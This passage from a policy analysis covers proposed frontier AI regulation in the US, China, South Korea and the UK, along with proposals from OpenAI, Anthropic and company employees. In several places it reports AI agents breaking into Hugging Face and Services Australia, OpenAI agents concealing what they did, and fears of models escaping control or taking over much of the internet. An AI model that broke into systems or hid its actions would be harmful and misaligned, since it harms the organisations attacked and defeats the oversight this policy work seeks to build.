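The secretary might not have been able to issue the order. Like the state laws, the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable 5 was right, the risk was nowhere near that large. However, the word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it appears to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present for years before any harm is close. A secretary could rely on that wording to use the power broadly.

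The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This only partly addresses the complaint that the administration had built a licensing system without rules, because an official could still send an export-control letter and give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. The company would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

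The secretary would still depend on others for information about internal models. Registration would identify the larger developers, but most of the evidence would come from the developers' summaries, incident reports and verifiers. The secretary might still not know about a training run by an unregistered start-up.

### What a duty of care would add

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a different approach, a duty of care for AI developers. The negotiators included John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*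 (Rozen, 2026) says the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Negligence law already imposes this duty in many situations, but enforcing it requires a victim who can sue. The Senate's version of this duty would let the government act even without such a victim. If it had been law, officials could have questioned OpenAI about the research model that reached the internet in September.

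The duty would also apply to risks that a company overlooked in its framework, and the government could call a weak promise unreasonable even if the company had kept it.

The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable, which Rozen could not establish from the talks. American judges sometimes use a formula from Learned Hand, who also wrote the 1932 tugboat ruling. A precaution is required if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L):

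B < P × L

Suppose better isolation of a test network costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so skipping the precaution would be careless. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving is $1 million and the company may reasonably skip it. Nobody knows which reduction is closer to the truth for frontier models, so the outcome would depend heavily on whose estimate the secretary or a court believed.

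The FRONTIER Act has no general duty of care. Verifiers would instead judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if the company could remove most of the danger for $2 million. A duty of care based on Hand's formula would require the company to spend the money. It would be stricter on this point and also easier to apply, because it involves assessing one precaution at a time rather than valuing everything a model might do.

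#### Whether the duty would reach training and internal use

An earlier Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would have required developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", according to the National Law Review, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the duty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft as a move towards treating AI like other products in liability law. On that wording, a developer would have owed no such duty to Hugging Face or Services Australia, because they were not using the models that broke into their systems.

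The September proposal aims at catastrophic risk, which could include harm to strangers, but its reported terms concern the design and testing of "products" and a power to block their "release". A duty to design a product safely would affect how a company trained it, but might not apply to a model the company never meant to sell. The power to block release would not stop the company's engineers from using such a model themselves. The negotiators could change this by replacing "products" with "models" and adding internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

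In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They also wanted the government to write the safety standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, put more weight on testing. In September she said that scientists at the national laboratories should test whether the most powerful models can support sophisticated cyberattacks or help people build biological or nuclear weapons. On 7 October she published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make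 it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Testing by the national laboratories would give officials their own evidence, unlike a duty of care enforced through company documents. Whether it helped with internal models would depend on when companies had to submit them.

### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption has divided Congress longer than any other part of these bills. In 2025 the Senate considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper, objected that an early version would replace state and local laws "with nothing" for a decade. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

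The case for one national rule is stronger for development than for most uses of AI, because a company can turn off a hiring tool in Illinois but can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* describes the argument that companies would have to design their products around the strictest state's law, which would let California make policy for the country. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise developers "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

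So far, the burden of conflicting state rules looks small. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording, and a company can satisfy all three by meeting the earliest deadline and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The argument is as much about what other states might do next as about the existing laws.

Opponents fear losing the state laws that impose the only binding American duties written for frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and they warn Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". How serious this danger is depends on each bill's text.

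The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper thought this could override all three frontier laws. The draft could also have stopped a state from passing a law like SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI in return for preempting state laws.

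The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no end date. It covers developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the pre-emption's targets. Ordinary negligence claims and laws protecting children would survive. On a literal reading, a state law requiring a shutdown switch would also survive, because it falls outside the three covered subjects. California's whistleblower protections might survive for the same reason.

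For these subjects the FRONTIER Act would mostly replace state duties with equal or stricter ones, so the objection is weaker than it was against the 2025 moratorium. But the bill could leave a gap, because section 9, which overrides state law, would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, and the federal ones would not bind anyone until 1 March 2028. States could argue that their rules would survive because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations" and theirs are not new, but the sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

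The objection is strongest against the Senate proposal as reported, which would block states from enforcing their laws on certain risks. One aide gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples. If the federal duty that replaced those laws applied only to products, developers might no longer have to tell any government about the risks of using their models internally.

### Prospects after January

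Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act has been referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) reported that a Senate bill might appear by mid-September. Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) found that no text had been published as of 14 September and noted that Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess.

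The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again. The remaining route this year would be to attach an AI measure to a larger bill, as supporters of the moratorium tried to do in 2025.

Party control also changes in January. Democrats will choose the committee chairs in any chamber they gain, and those chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing. The FRONTIER Act could survive the change better than most bills, because Trahan could lead it in a Democratic House and Obernolte could still bring Republican votes. A Democratic majority would probably want narrower pre-emption, stronger testing or both.

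The president will still be able to veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. On 14 September Trump said that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools, which Rozen took as an indication that he would not sign new rules for AI. But Trump wants a single national framework in place of state laws, and only Congress can reliably provide one. Democrats could therefore offer to support a framework in exchange for binding duties on developers.

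## China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China, South Korea and the United Kingdom each leave unreleased models mostly unregulated, but for different reasons. China's main regulation on generative AI expressly excludes them. South Korea's law imposes safety duties throughout a model's life, but these may bind only companies that supply AI to others. The UK has no statute on frontier models, and its expert testers depend on companies to give them access.

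### China

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", as worded in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China* has the same meaning.

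The exclusion covers use as well as research, which settles a question the EU's AI Act leaves open. A developer in Hangzhou could have its engineers use a new model for a year to write code and help design its successor, and it would have no obligations under the Measures. The same would be true if it sold the model only abroad. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the exclusion as covering both research and internal applications, and describes the final text as more tolerant of immature services than the April 2023 draft.

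#### Before a public launch

The rules are much stricter at launch. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this description to most general chatbots. In practice this is close to an approval regime for public services, because a developer applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for registration before it launches. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

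Under a February 2024 technical standard for the assessment, which a national standard has since replaced, testers asked the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. They also checked that the model refused questions it should refuse. Most of the standard concerns content. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the main duties under the Measures include keeping output in line with socialist core values, preventing false information and discrimination, and protecting privacy. A model that could find unknown flaws in power-grid software might pass these tests easily.

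#### Rules on training data

The Measures do contain rules about training. Their chapter on technology development, as translated in LexisNexis' *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, opens with a promise to support innovation. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent to use personal information where the law requires it, and work to make the data accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires clear instructions for the people who label data.

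The 2024 standard barred developers from using a source if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. It also required them to have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% of the sample had to be acceptable.

These rules cover how a company trains its model, but they bind the company only as a provider. A company that plans to launch a product has reason to follow them from the start, because replacing bad data later could mean training the model again. A company that does not plan to release its model can ignore them, although it still has to obey China's general laws on copyright and personal information.

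Enforcement also focuses on released services. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a provider where its training data came from, how much there was and how its algorithms work. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the final text dropped the draft's fines and termination of services. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first tell the provider to correct the problem, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. A suspension cuts off customers but does not stop the developer from training models.

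#### Ethics reviews and frontier risks

A separate set of Chinese rules, the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, has covered research itself since December 2023. Institutions working in ethically sensitive fields, including AI companies, must set up review committees, which have to approve covered research before it starts. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety risks. These requirements apply earlier than any in the American state laws. But each institution appoints its own committee, and the list of projects needing outside review does not mention computing power or hacking, so a general-purpose model might get only the internal review.

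China has also begun to address frontier risks explicitly. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to build weapons, but compliance is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no requirements for developers to meet before a training run.

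The published rules probably understate what Chinese officials can do. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and in 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. A government with that power could probably also order a developer informally to stop a training run. But China has no public rule saying when it would do so, and no duty on developers to report a training run that the government might want to stop.

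### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier models a legislative world first. That description is fair if the comparison is limited to countries, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

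The duties are in Article 32 and apply to what the government calls high-performance AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as operations per second, but it is a cumulative total. Operators of such systems may have to adopt a risk management plan and user protection measures covering the system's life cycle, and report on them to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A model that meets the compute threshold may still fall outside the rules, because a draft safety notice that Baker Botts summarised before the Act took effect added criteria based on risk.

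#### Training or supply

The definition of who owes the duties suggests that they do not begin during training, although the term "life cycle" suggests that they do. Article 2(7)(a) defines an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides AI", in the translation by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. It is not clear that a company that trains a model for its own staff has provided it to anyone.

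If a company in Seoul sells a translation app and also trains a frontier model that it keeps for its researchers, the Act can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the company is a developer only of the AI it provides, so the frontier model is outside the Act. On a wider reading, selling the app makes it a regulated company, and Article 32 then covers every system it has above the threshold. The wider reading makes better sense of "life cycle", since a plan that started at launch would miss most of a model's life, but the narrow one is closer to the words of the definition. If the company sold no AI, its frontier model would be outside the Act on either reading. ZwillGen, another law firm, complains that the Act gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain each requirement applies to.

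The Korean threshold is based on cumulative compute, which creates a further delay because a model can be most of the way through its training run before passing it. California avoids this by also counting the compute a company intends to use. A Korean developer could argue that it had no high-performance system until it reached the threshold, although a life-cycle plan written then would still have to address the risks from earlier development.

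The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American firms to assess compliance before launch and says that governance now has to be addressed "at market entry, not after launch". This means the ministry would normally learn of a model when its developer was about to sell it.

If the ministry suspects that a company covered by the Act has breached Article 32, it can demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to stop or correct the violation. The violation would be a failure to manage or report risk, because the Act does not prohibit training dangerous models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.02% of the cost of a $100 million training run, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

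The South Korean government may learn more about AI development as a sponsor than as a regulator. Since 2025 it has given selected Korean companies chips to build national foundation models, and it reviews their progress and drops the weaker teams. It could attach safety conditions to the chips and take them back from any company that violated the conditions. It could not do this with a company that bought its own chips.

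### The United Kingdom

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* reports that Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results. The new government made a similar but vaguer commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme.

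No such bill has appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which will let companies test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The UK's closest equivalent to a frontier law is the power that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers to make regulations on AI safety. Rough (2026) says in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that this power is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content and that ministers had not used it by mid-October.

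#### What existing regulators can do

Britain therefore relies on regulators set up for other purposes. The one most able to affect training is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns, and resumed it that September with an easier way to opt out. The ICO was concerned about the use of people's posts and had no reason to ask what the model would be able to do.

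British workplace safety law might cover the development of frontier models, though no one has yet tried to use it that way. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health and safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can halt an activity that risks serious injury. The Act applies even if nothing is sold. But an inspector would have to show that a particular piece of work posed a risk of physical harm, which would be hard if only the developer had measured the model's abilities.

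The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists problems with existing protections, including in the design and development of AI and in regulators' testing before it enters the market.

#### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the UK government's main source of knowledge about frontier models. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who test models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access has been under threat.

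The institute's position is similar to that of CAISI, the American testing centre, with the added difficulty that most of the companies are foreign. In October the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This suggests access to American models may now depend partly on the US government.

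In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) unintentionally makes a good case for giving AISI more power. He recalls that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people with the right to enter mills. AISI has 25 times as many experts but can inspect AI developers only by invitation.

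After the break-in at Hugging Face, the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements existed, in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Rough adds that the OpenAI agents took steps to conceal what they were doing. If so, that strengthens the case for treating the incident as reportable deception under the American state laws.

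That month, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Such powers could turn off a data centre in Wales but not one in Texas.

#### The cyber security amendment

The government responded in October with *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in which Narayan (2026) accepted that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks. The Cabinet Office said ministers would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. But Narayan's message to developers was still about release: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

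On 19 October the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. These would be the first British powers to require the cooperation that companies now give AISI voluntarily. Ministers would still have to consult industry and pass secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

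The difficulty is again what triggers coverage. Smith says the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. It would not cover a developer because of a prototype that no essential service uses. But a company already covered because of its products might also have to answer questions about its prototypes, as OpenAI and Anthropic have had to in the EU.

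Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a wide power, and that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. The first objection is strong. For the second, Smith cites a finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the US. Britain had no frontier statute, so the 7% must have had other causes, and the difference between the two figures is at most a rough guide to how many more releases European-style rules might delay or prevent.

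Smith also says that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company and can train its models elsewhere.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what the committee sees as ten gaps. These include the lack of statutory access to models, weak controls on training, containment and internal use, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Its proposed remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could apply before release, depending on how it is drafted.

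### One training run in three places

Suppose a company uses lawful data to train the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model in Shenzhen, Seoul or Manchester, and lets only its own researchers use it.

| | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell the government about the run | None under the Interim Measures; an ethics review may create a record | Possibly a report under Article 32, if the company also supplies AI | None |
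| What officials could find out | A great deal if they asked, mostly through general state powers | Documents and inspections, if they suspected a breach by a covered company | What the company chose to show AISI, plus answers on personal data |
| What they could stop | Probably anything, but under no published rule on dangerous models | A breach of the risk duties, with small fines | Unlawful use of personal data, or work that risks serious injury |

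In all three countries, officials could act on a training run only after someone told them about it. A large data centre in Manchester would be publicly known, but the UK's AISI would have no right to ask what was running in it. South Korea is the closest to a workable system, because it already has a threshold, a life-cycle duty and a ministry with inspectors. Its parliament could close much of the gap by changing "develops and provides" to "develops or provides" and counting planned computing power towards the threshold. The UK would have to create its system from scratch.

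A British law on training would also cover few training runs because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. This is one reason the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking international action. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that, after a letter from AISI dated 29 November, Burnham promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety for 2027.

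## Proposals from AI companies

The companies that a frontier AI law would cover have also proposed rules. In June 2026, OpenAI suggested compulsory government testing before release, and Anthropic suggested letting the government block dangerous models. In July, employees of several companies called for ways to slow AI development. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed giving the government power over training and internal use as well.

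| Proposal (2026) | Release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint, June | Compulsory government test, with no power to block | Periodic outside assessments | Security for unreleased weights |
| Anthropic framework, June | Published tests, outside review and a possible power to block | Six-monthly risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | Security for the whole development environment |
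| Employees' letter, July | Not its subject | Not its main subject | Tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Anthropic draft bill, October | A court could block it in narrow cases | A court could block "use" in the same cases | Some provisions on containment and automated research |
| Amodei's principles, November | Compulsory tests and a power to block | Risk assessment, a power to block, and a wait before use in AI research | Risk assessment and a power to block |

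### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI now tests models only by agreement, and the requirement would begin once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response.

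Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to test only two, the third model could be released untested, however capable it was.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the evaluation is "not really a gate". Publishing the findings may embarrass a developer, and a lawsuit may punish it later, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension when they run late. This seems better than OpenAI's rule, because it would still stop an understaffed agency from delaying a product indefinitely.

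For internal models, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. The assessments would cover highly capable models in internal use, security and monitoring, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The results would go to CAISI. None of the state laws provides for this kind of independent technical assessment. However, the blueprint doesn't say how often the assessments would happen or require one before staff start using a new model. Under these rules, the compulsory evaluation of GPT-6 Astra could have come after OpenAI's own researchers had started using it.

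OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models", a narrower duty than the state laws impose. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI applies the word "deployment" to internal use, so the duty might cover a model that staff rely on. It is unlikely to cover a model still being tested, like the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so the narrower duty could replace the broader ones.

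OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules and Congress then adopts them. Khan is concerned that Congress could override state laws before there are reliable tests for loss of control or self-improvement, because an override can take a day while the tests may take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act has a similar timing gap.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. It covers developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test also covers developers that sell nothing, which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would mostly not cover.

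The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" ones it uses internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review of where it disagreed and whether the redactions were justified. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in high-stakes cases.

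If Anthropic's staff started using a model the day after one risk report, the company might not disclose it publicly until the next report, six months later. Releasing the model could lead to earlier disclosure, but Anthropic's framework requires a system card only for "general access". The framework would therefore not have required one for Claude Mythos Preview, which only partners received, although the state laws treat partner access as deployment.

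The security duties begin earlier than the framework's other duties. A developer would have to protect its weights, training infrastructure and internal processes against outsiders and its own staff, hire people to attack its defences, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. The framework also removes the condition that a theft of weights must cause death or injury before a developer has to report it. It keeps that condition for loss of control, so most of the break-ins of 2026 would still have gone unreported.

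#### The power to block

Anthropic wants fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. It also wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. It suggests that an agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could do so if the developer had not completed its reports, if its evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if either had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

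One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a company and its evaluator both judged a model safe, the company could proceed even if government scientists disagreed. Another would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Two days after Anthropic published these ideas, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline, which made the worry about arbitrary power seem more realistic.

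None of the listed remedies would stop a training run. A ban on "deployment" might include internal use, since the framework refers to models that a company "deploys internally", but the framework does not say so.

### Pacing and embedded evaluators

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes this phrase in *How to pace the US frontier* and takes it to mean controlling when anyone develops AI above a given level of ability. This differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's goals in June, because a company could publish every report and pass every test and still develop models faster than anyone could learn to control them.

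Amodei adopted the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of reckless agents would do. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay proposes starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

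Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. An embedded evaluator could notice that a test network was open to the internet before the test began, while an auditor who comes once a year might learn of it only afterward. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

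Amodei compares evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to the voluntary version. An evaluator who is there by invitation can publish a complaint, subject to the company's confidentiality rules, but can't make the company change anything. Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn report show how little of such a complaint might reach the public.

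### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a model's release or use could be blocked only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

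The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order blocking a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

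Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence and could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

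#### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's draft bill contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out newer ideas, such as pacing, that the company was still working on. He also said Anthropic would revise the part on state law to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

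Cimino defended the damage threshold on the grounds that California uses it, while accepting that it was probably time to reconsider it. The defence is only partly convincing, because California uses the figure to help decide which risks a company must write about, whereas Anthropic's draft uses it to decide when the government may intervene. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its power to stop a model, so critics who prefer that bill can't object to the draft on the threshold alone. The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use until a court had ruled.

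Cimino compared the blocking procedure to emergency court orders in workplace and chemical safety, and said the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are limited, while losing control of an advanced AI might be permanent. The requirement that a danger be imminent is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's September essay. A danger expected in six to 12 months would probably not count as imminent, so the government might have to wait until a model could do the damage before asking a judge to stop it.

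The draft also falls short of what Anthropic asked for in June. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have more power to block models than any proposal then in Congress would give it. By October, the FRONTIER Act offered a stronger blocking power than Anthropic's own text. Anthropic had also opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its June framework. As critics describe it, the draft leaves out the framework's suggestions for licensing and rating evaluators.

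Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security and says it handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. The draft is weak on blocking, probably in part because of Anthropic's experience in June. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the draft might not have prevented another letter like the one in June.

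### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
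- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advanced across the industry.

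Under the second principle, the government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. In theory, the power to block training fills the main gap in the June framework, because an agency could stop a training run at a company with no products and no plans to sell any. It would also give the embedded evaluators' findings the consequences that Karpf said they lacked.

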